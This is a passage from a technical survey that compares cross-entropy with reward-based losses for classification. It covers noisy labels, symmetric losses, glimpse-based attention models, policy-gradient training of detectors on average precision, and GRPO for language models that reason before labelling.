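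Reverse cross-entropy swaps the label and the prediction in cross-entropy, giving −Σₖ πₖ log yₖ. The labelled class's term is zero because log 1 = 0. The other terms contain log 0, which is undefined, so a negative constant A replaces it. The result is |A|(1 − p), which is again the reward term up to a scale factor and an additive constant. At A = −2, it equals mean absolute error.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, add reverse cross-entropy to ordinary cross-entropy:

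α CE + β|A|(1 − p) = α(CE − λp) + constant, with λ = β|A|/α.

Symmetric cross-entropy is therefore the mixed loss multiplied by α. Wang and colleagues derived it from information theory, not reinforcement learning. Their main experiments, with A = −4, covered a very wide range of reward weights.

| Dataset | α | β | Reward weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 1 | 40 |
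| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The MNIST setting uses almost only the reward, while the CIFAR-100 setting uses almost only cross-entropy, with a loss six times as large.

Generalized cross-entropy takes another route between the same endpoints. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, define it as

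(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes −log p, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, while the mixed loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 1 + λp. The next table gives each multiplier relative to its value at p = 0.9.

| p | Cross-entropy | Mixed loss, λ = 40 | Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Reward alone |
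|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 |

The mixed loss and generalized cross-entropy give similar weights to examples whose labels have a predicted probability p of about 0.01 or more. Below that, the weight under generalized cross-entropy keeps falling towards zero, while the weight under the mixed loss levels off because the cross-entropy part contributes a fixed minimum. A label that the model confidently rejects therefore keeps some influence under the mixed loss but almost none under generalized cross-entropy.

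Generalized cross-entropy also distorts probabilities. Its optimum raises each true probability to the power 1/(1 − q) and rescales the results to sum to one. With q = 0.7, a true risk of 10% is predicted as 0.07%, compared with 0.3% for the mixed loss at λ = 40. Here temperature scaling would undo the distortion exactly, since raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is the same as multiplying the logits by a constant.

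### Why the reward tolerates uniformly wrong labels

Suppose there are K classes and each training label is wrong with probability η. The noise is uniform if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. Ghosh and colleagues call a loss symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is the same constant C, whatever the classifier reports. They prove that minimizing a symmetric loss on noisy labels also minimizes it on clean ones, provided that

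η < (K − 1)/K.

Let R be the average loss with clean labels. With noisy labels, the classifier incurs the loss on the right label with probability 1 − η. Each wrong label appears with probability η/(K − 1), and by symmetry the losses on the wrong labels add up to C minus the loss on the right one. The average noisy loss is therefore

(1 − η)R + [η/(K − 1)](C − R) = Cη/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]R.

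The first term is a constant, and the factor in front of R is positive whenever η is below (K − 1)/K. Any classifier that minimizes R therefore minimizes the noisy loss too.

The reward term satisfies the condition because 1 − p, summed over all labels, is K − 1. It tolerates noise rates up to 90% with ten classes and 50% with two, the points at which the right label stops being more common than any particular wrong one. At 40% noise with ten classes, the factor is 0.56, so the noise weakens the reward signal by almost half but doesn't change which classifier is best.

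Cross-entropy isn't symmetric. Its sum over all labels is S = −Σₖ log πₖ, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable and grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Putting the mixed loss L into the same calculation gives a noisy loss of

[1 − ηK/(K − 1)]L + [η/(K − 1)]S + constant,

with L and S averaged over the data. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, use this split to explain the symmetry condition. The S term penalizes confidence even when the classifier is right. Raising λ strengthens the reward inside L and leaves the S term unchanged, so the penalty matters less, but it disappears completely only if the designer removes cross-entropy.

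With ten classes and 40% label noise, a photograph that certainly shows a cat is labelled "cat" 60% of the time and each other class 4.4% of the time. The predicted probability of "cat" that minimises cross-entropy is 60%. The mixed loss raises this optimum to 71% at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 5 and 98% at λ = 40. With reward alone it is 100%, as it would be with clean labels.

Sharpening therefore gives the better answer here, although it distorted the predicted risk of disease above. No loss can be both symmetric and minimized only by the true probabilities, because a symmetric loss has the same optimum on the noisy and clean labels, while the true probabilities are 60% on the noisy labels and 100% on the clean ones. For example, replacing the reward with squared error to protect calibration would give up the guarantee against label noise.

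The guarantee also has limits. "Cat" is the most probable class at every λ, including zero, so with unlimited data, a flexible enough network trained with cross-entropy alone would also predict the right class, and wrong labels would harm only its probabilities. The theorem matters for classification when the network can't fit every input separately, because the S term can then change the best available decision boundary. The theorem concerns average losses over the whole population, so it doesn't cover memorization, in which a network learns the wrong labels of individual training examples. It also doesn't show that training will find the optimum.

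Real annotation errors are rarely uniform, since people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. For errors that depend on the class, Ghosh and colleagues prove noise tolerance under stricter conditions. Within every class, the right label must be more common than any single wrong one, and some classifier must achieve zero loss on clean data.

### Experiments with wrong labels

In most experiments, researchers corrupt a chosen share of the training labels and test on clean ones. Ghosh and colleagues did this first with small networks. On MNIST with 60% uniform noise, networks trained with cross-entropy reached 58.9% accuracy, and those trained with mean absolute error reached 98.0%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 30.8% and 53.3%.

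Reward alone did much worse on a harder dataset. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained a ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 labels, mean absolute error never exceeded 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven. This slow learning, described in the previous section, led them to propose generalized cross-entropy as a compromise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform label noise, it reached 61.8% at q = 0.7, against 48.2% for cross-entropy and 9.0% for mean absolute error. When they instead swapped labels between similar CIFAR-10 classes at a rate of 40%, generalized cross-entropy reached 76.7%, against 80.1% for cross-entropy. They suggest that the network confidently assigned wrong labels to similar-looking images, and the loss then kept those labels.

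Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated version ignores every example with p below 0.5, much as Li and colleagues' fine-tuning method ignored unlikely tokens. Truncation raised the accuracy on swapped labels to 82.3%. At the start of training, p is below 0.5 for nearly every example, so Zhang and Sabuncu trained on all of them for the first 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 before dropping any.

Wang and colleagues then tested the mixed loss itself. Their CIFAR-10 results with uniform noise used an eight-layer network:

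| Loss | Clean | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.3% | 78.7% | 66.6% | 34.8% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 86.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 40.8% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, λ = 40 | 89.3% | 85.3% | 80.1% | 53.8% |

The reward term did not reduce accuracy on clean labels, and it helped more as label noise increased. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million shop photographs whose labels come from the surrounding text and are correct about 62% of the time. Symmetric cross-entropy reached 71.0% accuracy on it, compared with 68.8% for cross-entropy.

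Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to classes that the network fails to learn with cross-entropy alone. With 40% label noise, that network gave correctly labelled images of one hard CIFAR-10 class an average probability of only about 0.5, and adding the reward at λ = 60 raised this to 0.95. But a calibrated network's probability on such data should be 0.6, so the low confidence mostly reflects the label noise. The formula for the optimum gives 0.99 at λ = 60, so sharpening alone could account for the rise. Sharpening can't account for the change in accuracy, though. Accuracy on that class was about 60% with cross-entropy alone, and with the reward no class was below about 75%.

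Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain. At 60% noise, symmetric cross-entropy reached 41.5% accuracy and cross-entropy 25.4%. Yet λ was only 0.07, so no example's multiplier could exceed another's by more than 7%. The sixfold increase in the size of the loss is a more likely cause, since it raises the effective learning rate and weakens weight decay relative to the loss. But on CIFAR-10 they found that multiplying cross-entropy by five only made overfitting worse, so this explanation is a guess.

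Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, tuning weight decay separately for each loss. They also tested subtracting a loss's average over all possible labels, which makes the loss symmetric and so keeps the guarantee without relying on reward alone. For cross-entropy, the result is the average logit minus the label's logit. Mean absolute error protects against noise by shrinking the gradient of examples that look wrong, whereas this loss's gradient stays just as large on examples the network already gets right. The loss is convex in the logits, and they prove that no other convex loss is symmetric if it treats all classes alike and never rises with the label's logit. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) had described symmetry as too strict to allow a convex loss, and attributed underfitting to this strictness.

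The α-MAE loss combines the symmetrized cross-entropy with the reward term, so it resembles a mixed loss, but its cross-entropy part does not invalidate the guarantee.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 32.6% | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% |
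| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 47.9% | 16.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 39.9% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 21.5% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.0% | 87.9% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 48.4% | 11.7% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% |

The large benefit of the mixed loss on CIFAR-10 was replicated at 40% noise but not at 80%, where symmetric cross-entropy scored ten points below cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues had found it nineteen points above. On CIFAR-100 it hardly differed from cross-entropy. α-MAE did best at both noise levels but lost one to three points on clean labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned their losses at 80% noise, which gives those losses an advantage at that level, but α-MAE also beat the other recent methods they tested on versions of both datasets with real human labelling errors.

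The training schedule mattered as much as the loss. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues replaced cosine decay with a constant learning rate and a single drop near the end, the accuracy of generalized cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise rose from 46.3% to 58.4%. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) reports more extreme examples on MNIST. Long training at a constant learning rate made mean absolute error fit the wrong labels too, despite its robustness guarantee, and raising or lowering the learning rate made cross-entropy look robust. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) likewise finds that generalized cross-entropy gains accuracy quickly, then levels off or declines as the network overfits, so the robust losses delay memorization but don't reliably prevent it.

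Osband's *Planning to Learn* uses noisy labels to compare losses that apply the reward at different stages of training. The horizon loss turns to reward only late in training, so a model trained with it should learn common patterns first and then stop fitting labels that contradict them. As uniform label noise rose from 10% to 50%, the horizon loss's advantage over cross-entropy in top-1 accuracy grew from 3.3 to 7.3 points with ResNet-50 and from 0.1 to 2.7 points on MNIST. The exact policy gradient, which was tested on noisy labels only for MNIST, overtook cross-entropy at 20% noise.

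Osband also tracked the probability that the MNIST networks gave to the wrong labels in a training set with 30% noise. Under cross-entropy, it dipped early and then kept rising as the network memorized them. Under the horizon loss, it followed the same path for the first half of training, then fell to about a third of cross-entropy's final value. This supports introducing the reward late when labels are unreliable. But the evidence comes from training with constant learning rates, and cosine decay had removed most of the horizon loss's advantage on clean ImageNet labels. The ImageNet noise results also come from only three runs per noise level. *NLKI* (2025), a framework for answering questions about images, uses a simpler delay on data with an estimated 10% to 30% of wrong labels. It trains with cross-entropy for two epochs, then switches to a robust loss such as symmetric cross-entropy.

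### Hard examples with correct labels

The reward does not distinguish mislabelled examples from difficult ones. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "fox" and a correctly labelled photograph of a fox from an odd angle may both have p = 0.01, and every loss in this section that depends only on p gives them the same weight. Reducing the weight of examples with low p helps only if most of them are mislabelled.

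In Ou and Zhang's results on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, mean absolute error reached only 10.3% accuracy on the training set, while cross-entropy reached almost 100%. With a hundred classes, the correct label of every example starts with a probability of about 0.01, so the loss gives every example little weight, as it would a mislabelled one. Symmetric cross-entropy, which keeps the cross-entropy term, avoided this problem, reaching almost 100% accuracy on the training set and 71.1% on the test set, against 71.0% on the test set for cross-entropy.

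Ou and Zhang also stretched the weighting curve of mean absolute error to suit the number of classes, so that examples at the starting probability received a substantial weight. Test accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 rose from 3.7% to 71.0%, and with 40% noise it rose from 1.3% to 60.6%. A classifier can therefore discount unlikely labels and still learn a hard dataset, provided that the discount doesn't apply to every example at the start of training.

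Once training starts, p carries some information about which labels are wrong. Correct examples of a class resemble each other, so learning one helps with the others, while each wrong label has to be learned separately. Ou and Zhang measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by dividing the average weight of correctly labelled examples by that of mislabelled ones. The ranges below cover three levels of uniform noise.

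| Loss | Weight ratio, uniform noise | Accuracy lost, uniform noise | Weight ratio, human errors | Accuracy lost, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.39–0.77 | 15–51 points | 0.53 | 29 points |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 0.99–1.51 | 4–27 points | 0.86 | 16 points |
| Mean absolute error | 3.2–3.6 | 2–12 points | 1.32 | 10 points |

Cross-entropy gives wrong labels more weight than right ones because the network has already learned most of the right ones. The reward term reverses this for uniform noise, but for human errors symmetric cross-entropy still gives wrong labels slightly more weight. People tend to mislabel images that are hard to recognize, and the predicted probabilities separate right from wrong labels less well on those images.

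Wang and colleagues' results on hard classes also fit this account. The correctly labelled images in their hard class had an average p of about 0.5, where the reward's gradient on the logit gap is largest. At λ = 60, an image with p = 0.5 gets about ten times the weight of one with p = 0.01, whereas under cross-entropy alone it gets about half the weight. The reward therefore helped a hard class whose correctly labelled images were already at about 0.5, and would have done little for such images if they had stayed at 0.01.

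How often the reward discounts correct labels depends on the data. Suppose a set of 1,000 scans has 20 wrong labels, and the network assigns p = 0.01 to all of them and to 50 correct labels. Five of every seven labels that the reward discounts are then correct. If 400 labels were wrong instead of 20, only one in nine would be. An engineer can estimate this share by checking a sample of low-probability training examples by hand. In disease screening, the correct but unlikely labels may include most of the rare positive cases. A large reward weight would then slow down learning from those cases and make the network underestimate the risk for similar patients.

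## Rewards for hidden choices and whole-dataset measures

When the label determines the reward for every answer, adding the reward only changes how much each example counts. A reward can do more when the system makes a choice that no label covers, such as which part of a photograph to examine. It can also represent a measure that depends on many examples at once, or performance on data outside the training set.

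### Why a sampled choice needs a reward

Suppose a network can examine only one of two regions of the cat photograph, the ears or the background. It picks the ears with probability 0.3. It then gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if it has seen the ears and 0.4 if it has seen the background. Write π(l) for the probability of picking region l, and pₗ for the probability of the correct label after seeing that region. With an agreement reward,

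J = Σₗ π(l) pₗ = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

∇J = Σₗ π(l) ∇pₗ + Σₗ π(l) pₗ ∇log π(l).

The first sum in the gradient, the reweighted cross-entropy update from earlier, trains the classifier. The second sum trains the choice of region. Here it raises the log-odds of picking the ears with a weight of 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.105.

Cross-entropy on a sampled region has no term that trains the choice of region. If the system draws the background, the loss is −log 0.4, and backpropagation changes how the network classifies the background. The gradient can't pass through the random draw, so it doesn't change how the system chooses a region.

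With only two regions, a program could run the classifier on both instead of drawing one at random. It could then minimize the average cross-entropy, −Σₗ π(l) log pₗ, which has an exact gradient for the region probabilities as well as for the classifier. This doubles the computation, and with many regions it would require too much.

### The recurrent attention model

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, introduced a design that later systems still follow. It classifies an image from a short series of glimpses:

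1. The system crops a small patch of the image, plus larger patches around it at lower resolution, and a glimpse network turns them into features.
2. A core network combines these features with its memory of earlier glimpses.
3. A location network outputs a position, and the system samples the next location from a normal distribution centred there.
4. After a fixed number of glimpses, an action network outputs the class probabilities.

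Cross-entropy trains the action network, and its gradient flows back through the core and glimpse networks. Only REINFORCE trains the location network, using an agreement reward on the final answer and a learned prediction of that reward as the baseline.

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the update for a sampled location l is

(R − b)(l − m)∇m / s².

If the baseline is 0.6, a right answer has an advantage of 0.4, which moves the mean towards every location the system just sampled, while a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, which moves it away. A single glimpse may get credit for a right answer it didn't contribute to, but over many draws, useful locations come before right answers more often than useless ones do.

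In this setup, only cross-entropy trains the class probabilities, so the reward does not push them toward overconfidence, as it can in the mixed loss. The reward weight λ mainly sets how fast the location network learns relative to the rest of the model.

Mnih and colleagues tested the model on MNIST digits placed at random positions in larger images, some of which also contained fragments of other digits as clutter. The table shows the test errors.

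| Images | Convolutional network | 4 glimpses | 8 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60 pixels, no clutter | 2.31% | 2.29% | 1.84% |
| 60 × 60 pixels, clutter | 7.83% | 7.10% | 5.23% |
| 100 × 100 pixels, clutter | 16.51% | 14.95% | 10.83% |

The model's advantage was larger on cluttered images, where it can ignore the clutter by looking elsewhere. The amount of computation it needed also stayed the same as the images grew. But the convolutional network had only one convolutional layer, so these results don't show that a glimpse-based model beats a good full-image classifier.

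### EVA and the value of learned glimpses

*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) updates the design with a stronger feature extractor and two recurrent layers, one for choosing locations and one for classifying. The reward is again 1 or 0, with a baseline. EVA adds the REINFORCE loss to the cross-entropy loss with equal weight, and applies cross-entropy after every glimpse instead of only the last. Three other loss terms regulate a gate between the two layers. EVA also samples locations more widely when its recent prediction errors have been changing.

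On CIFAR-10, EVA reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the 2014 model and 78.0% for a ResNet-18 given the whole image. However, the ResNet used a quarter of the computation, and 78% is low for CIFAR-10, on which Lemire Paquin and colleagues' cross-entropy network reached 93.5%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a pretrained MobileNet scored 80.4% on whole images, while EVA with a pretrained MobileNet inside it scored 71.9% and again used about four times the computation. Accuracy and speed are therefore poor reasons to use glimpses on ordinary photographs. Pan and colleagues are more interested in whether the sequence of glimpses resembles human eye movements and lets a person inspect how the system reached its answer.

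They also tested whether the learned locations matter, by replacing them after training:

| Glimpse locations | EVA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Learned | 79.8% |
| Learned, in shuffled order | 71.3% |
| Random | 70.5% |
| Always the centre | 57.6% |
| Always one corner | 19.6% |

The 9.3-point drop with random locations probably overstates the benefit of learning where to look, because the classifier had trained on glimpses chosen by the learned policy. A classifier trained on random glimpses might have adapted to them. Pan and colleagues also used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

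Learned locations made a larger difference in *Finding Short Signals in Long Irregular Time Series* by Hartvigsen, Thadajarassiri and colleagues (2023). Their system classifies long recordings by reading short windows around three moments. It divides the losses as the 2014 model does, with rewards of 1 and −1. On phone accelerometer data, learning which moments to read, rather than choosing them at random, raised accuracy from 60% to 81% for detecting walking, from 47% to 62% for running and from 73% to 91% for sleeping.

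The amount of input each system receives may explain the contrast. EVA's twelve detailed crops can cover up to three quarters of a CIFAR-10 image, and it also receives a wider area around each crop, so even random glimpses will usually include the object. However, three windows in a long recording can easily miss a short signal.

### Choosing which classifiers or data to consult

The hidden choice can also be which model to run. In *Sparsely Ensembled Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers via Reinforcement Learning*, Malashin (2021) trained several small networks, each on only some of the CIFAR-10 classes. An agent calls one network and uses its output to choose the next. Cross-entropy trains the part that combines the outputs into an answer, and a policy gradient with a learned baseline trains the part that chooses the networks. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for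 computing time. In the experiments, Malashin set the penalty to zero and fixed the number of calls instead.

The baseline without reinforcement learning was stacking, in which an ordinary network learns to combine the outputs of a fixed set of classifiers. Malashin tried every possible set from a pool of four classifiers and reported the best.

| Classifiers called | Best fixed set | Chosen for each image |
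|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 66.3% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.9% |

The agent receives only the classifiers' outputs, not the image, so its first call is the same for every image. With four calls, it uses the whole pool. It can adapt its choices to the image only with two or three calls, and in those settings it gained almost two points. In a larger pool of six, with all six calls allowed, stacking did slightly better than the agent, at 79.5% against 79.3%. Reinforcement learning is therefore useful here only if running every classifier takes too much compute.

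*AdaFuse* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to lung cancer screening. For each patient, a policy decides which of a CT scan, clinical variables and a text report to use, and how to combine them. Each of the 15 possible choices has its own pretrained classifier. Qu and colleagues kept these classifiers fixed because training them with the rest of the system lowered the result from 0.762 to 0.691. During joint training, a classifier that the policy rarely selects gets little training, so it earns low rewards and the policy selects it even less.

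These figures are AUCs (areas under the curve), where the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A fixed combination of scan and clinical variables had an AUC of 0.758 with half the computation. The test set had only 28 patients with cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for AdaFuse ran from 0.657 to 0.860, so there is no real evidence that choosing for each patient helped. On 858 patients from a separate screening programme, AdaFuse had an AUC of 0.749, better than the fixed combinations but worse than the scan alone (0.771). The result also depended heavily on the weights of the loss terms, which a later section discusses.

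### Differentiable alternatives to sampling

A designer can often replace the random choice with a smooth approximation and train it by ordinary backpropagation. For a choice from a list, the usual tool is Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the logits and applies a softmax that puts most of the weight on one option. The result is a mixture of options whose weights are differentiable with respect to the logits.

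Qu and colleagues compared AdaFuse with DynMM, an earlier system that uses Gumbel-Softmax to select data types. DynMM had an AUC of 0.754, which was not significantly different from AdaFuse's (p = 0.829). DynMM also makes all its selections at once, whereas AdaFuse makes them one after another, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

A Spatial Transformer computes each pixel of a glimpse, or crop, as a weighted average of nearby image pixels. The crop then changes smoothly as its position moves, so cross-entropy can train the position directly. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) used this method on cluttered digits in 100 × 100 images and cut the test error of earlier models by more than half. However, the gradient depends only on pixels near the current crop. If the crop covers an empty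 part of the image, the gradient contains little information about where the digit is, whereas a sampling policy may land on the digit by chance.

Smooth methods are better when there are few options and running them all during training takes little compute, because they avoid the noise of REINFORCE. In AdaFuse, for example, a program could run all 15 small classifiers on every training patient and compute the exact gradient of the cross-entropy part of the reward. Sampling is better when each option takes a lot of compute, when there are too many options to list, or when they can't be blended, as with a call to an outside program.

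### Measures that depend on the whole dataset

Cross-entropy over a dataset is the average of a loss computed separately for each example, but AUC can't be computed that way because it depends on how examples rank against each other. If a patient with cancer has a score of 0.3 and every healthy patient scores lower, that patient contributes as much as possible to the AUC. If half the healthy patients score higher, the contribution is half as large, even though the patient's score and label are the same.

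Average precision is even harder to divide up. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. To score one class, an evaluator ranks all boxes of that class in the dataset by confidence. At each correct box, it computes the precision, the share of boxes correct down to that point in the ranking. It then averages these values, counting each missed object as zero. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over all classes.

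Suppose the detector finds a cat in each of two photographs and also draws a wrong box in each:

| Photograph | Confidence of correct box | Confidence of wrong box | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both together | | | 0.83 |

Each photograph's ranking is perfect on its own, because the correct box comes first. When the boxes from A and B are ranked together, the wrong box from A comes above the correct box from B, so the precision at the second correct box is only 2/3. Adding up separate scores for each photograph can't reproduce this drop in precision.

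For AUC there is a simple solution without reinforcement. AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in the right order, and a smooth loss on each pair can replace the yes-or-no count:

log(1 + e^−(s₊ − s₋)),

where s₊ and s₋ are the two scores, measured as logits. If the positive example scores 1 and the negative example 2, the loss is 1.31, and its gradient pushes the two scores in opposite directions with a weight of 0.73. For a classifier that outputs a single score, this is usually better than a reward because it has no sampling noise.

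AdaFuse includes an AUC term in its reward because its policy chooses among fixed classifiers, and the pairwise loss has no gradient through a sampled choice. Qu and colleagues compare each patient with patients of the opposite class in the same training batch. Only 6.4% of the training patients had cancer, so a random batch of 32 would contain about two cancer patients. Qu and colleagues therefore built batches in which about 30% of patients had cancer.

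### Object detectors trained on average precision

An early attempt to use mAP as a reward, from 2018, is *Learning Globally Optimized Object Detector via Policy Gradient* by Rao, Lin and colleagues. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes, train on each one separately, and then delete any box that overlaps a more confident one. The deletion step has no gradient, so ordinary training ignores it. Rao and colleagues treat the selection of a set of boxes as the action. They sample ten selections per image, score each by the mAP on that image, and use the mAP after ordinary deletion as the baseline. The gradient of the loss for a box b is then

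−(r_b − r′ + γ) ∇log p_b,

where r_b is the box's share of the reward, r′ is the baseline and γ is the weight of cross-entropy. With γ = 1, the reward again only multiplies the cross-entropy update, but here the multiplier depends on the other boxes. Two boxes with the same label and the same probability can receive different weights, which isn't possible with an agreement reward.

Rao and colleagues started from detectors that had stopped improving under ordinary training. On COCO, their method raised one detector's mAP from 36.3 to 38.3, or to 37.6 without the cross-entropy term, and a stronger detector's from 37.7 to 39.5. A simpler change to the deletion step, which lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of removing them, needed no retraining but raised the first detector only to 36.9. Because the reward scores each image separately, it can't correct confidences that are inconsistent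 between images, as in the cat example.

Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, extended the approach to a detector that outputs boxes as a sequence of tokens. They first trained it to imitate the labelled boxes, then switched to REINFORCE with a second sampled output as the baseline. Their reward, a per-image substitute for mAP, was the number of objects found minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. They trained the confidences with a separate supervised loss. Reward and mAP increased together during training, and mAP on COCO rose from 39.2 to 54.3.

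Part of that gain came from starting with a weak detector, since one trained only to imitate tends to miss objects. An earlier detector of the same type and size, which used several hand-designed remedies, had reached 47.1. The margin of about seven points over that detector is a fairer estimate of what the reward added.

Recent work applies similar rewards to general models that handle both images and text. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) found that GRPO after supervised fine-tuning reduced repeated boxes and oversized boxes that enclose many objects. GRPO scores the model's own outputs, including mistakes that it never sees in supervised training. In *VLM-R1* (2025), however, a plain mAP reward led the model to output far too many boxes, and its benchmark results got worse. This is probably because wrong boxes ranked below the last correct one don't lower average precision,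 so extra guesses carry little penalty. Adding a reward term based on the number of boxes largely fixed this.

Pinto and colleagues also describe alternatives that don't use reinforcement learning, such as a set-based loss, which scores all the predicted boxes together, and an approximate gradient for average precision. These methods suit standard detectors and measures, for which researchers have already worked out the details. A reward is more useful for a new measure or for a model that generates its output step by step.

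### Held-out performance as a reward

Engineers usually set aside a validation set to check whether a classifier works on images it hasn't trained on. *Reinforcing Medical Image Classifier to Improve Generalization on Small Datasets* uses the validation set to compute a reward. For each training image, the program

1. picks a class, either the classifier's own choice or a random one
2. copies the classifier and takes one gradient step that makes the copy more likely to give that class for that image
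3. measures how much the step has lowered the loss on the training set and on the validation set, and adds the two reductions to get the reward
4. discards the copy.

After doing this for every image, the program updates the real classifier, raising the probability of classes with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others. It also applies a cross-entropy update at a tenth of the learning rate. (The printed formula multiplies this update by the advantage too, which would lower the probability of the correct label whenever the advantage was negative. The text describes ordinary cross-entropy, so this may be a misprint.)

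The three datasets were tiny. Each was split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives the average test error over ten random splits. The supervised classifier used dropout and a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

| Dataset | Images | Test images | Supervised | With the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 300 | 60 | 29.8% | 17.3% |
| Appendicitis scans | 100 | 20 | 30.5% | 22.0% |
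| Breast cancer scans | 60 | 12 | 27.5% | 18.3% |

These are large improvements, but the comparison favors the reinforced classifier. Its reward depends on the validation labels, so it learned from four fifths of the images, while the supervised classifier learned from three fifths. A fairer control would train the supervised classifier on both the training and validation sets. The paper also reports low p-values, but the ten splits reuse the same images, so they are not ten independent tests.

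A validation set that supplies the reward is no longer held out. On the bird images, each pass through the training set computes 180 rewards from the same 60 validation images, so the classifier can adapt to the peculiarities of those images. The paper then uses the same 60 images to choose the final version of the classifier. Selection alone can inflate the validation accuracy. If 100 classifiers each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would score about 92% on 60 images by luck. The test errors in the table avoid this problem because the test images weren't used for training or selection. But an engineer who had used the validation set this way would need fresh data to compare settings or decide when to stop.

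Reinforcement isn't necessary here either. For a small step of size α, the reward is approximately

r ≈ −α ∇(L_T + L_V) · ∇log π(y | x),

where L_T and L_V are the training and validation losses and y is the class picked for image x. This measures whether the step points in a direction that lowers both losses. A program could compute it from ordinary gradients, without testing a new copy on every image. It could also simply add the validation images to the training set and use cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, to decide when to stop. A held-out reward makes more sense when the measure has no gradient, such as a doctor's rating of the results, and when there are enough data to keep a separate test set.

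## Language models that reason before they classify

A language model can classify a film review by writing a few sentences about it and then a label. These sentences are a hidden choice, like the glimpse locations in the previous section. The dataset contains the review's label, "negative", but no reasoning that leads to it, so cross-entropy has a target only for the label.

### Training reasoning that no one has written

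As with the image regions, the expected agreement reward J averages the probability of the correct label over everything the model might write first. A program could compute that average exactly for two regions, but it has to sample for text, because even 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁰⁰ different texts.

Suppose a review labeled "negative" praises the photography and then calls the film tedious. The model weighs both remarks in 30% of its samples and gives "negative" a probability of 0.9. In the other 70%, it discusses only the photography and gives "negative" a probability of 0.2, so the average, J, is 0.41. Cross-entropy on the label would raise both probabilities, but it wouldn't make the better reasoning more common. It would also train the model to answer "negative" after reasoning that supports "positive", and so to disregard its own reasoning.

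An agreement reward on the final label fills the gap. If GRPO samples 16 outputs and six end in the right label, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each token then gets an advantage of 1.29 in the six successful outputs and −0.77 in the other ten. Reasoning that weighs both remarks leads to the right label more often, so it becomes more common over many samples. The signal is crude, because a text that misreads the review but happens to end in "negative" also gets 1.29, and such lucky guesses are frequent with only two classes. If all 16 outputs are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that review. When each output has a 5% chance of ending in the right label, this happens in 44% of groups.

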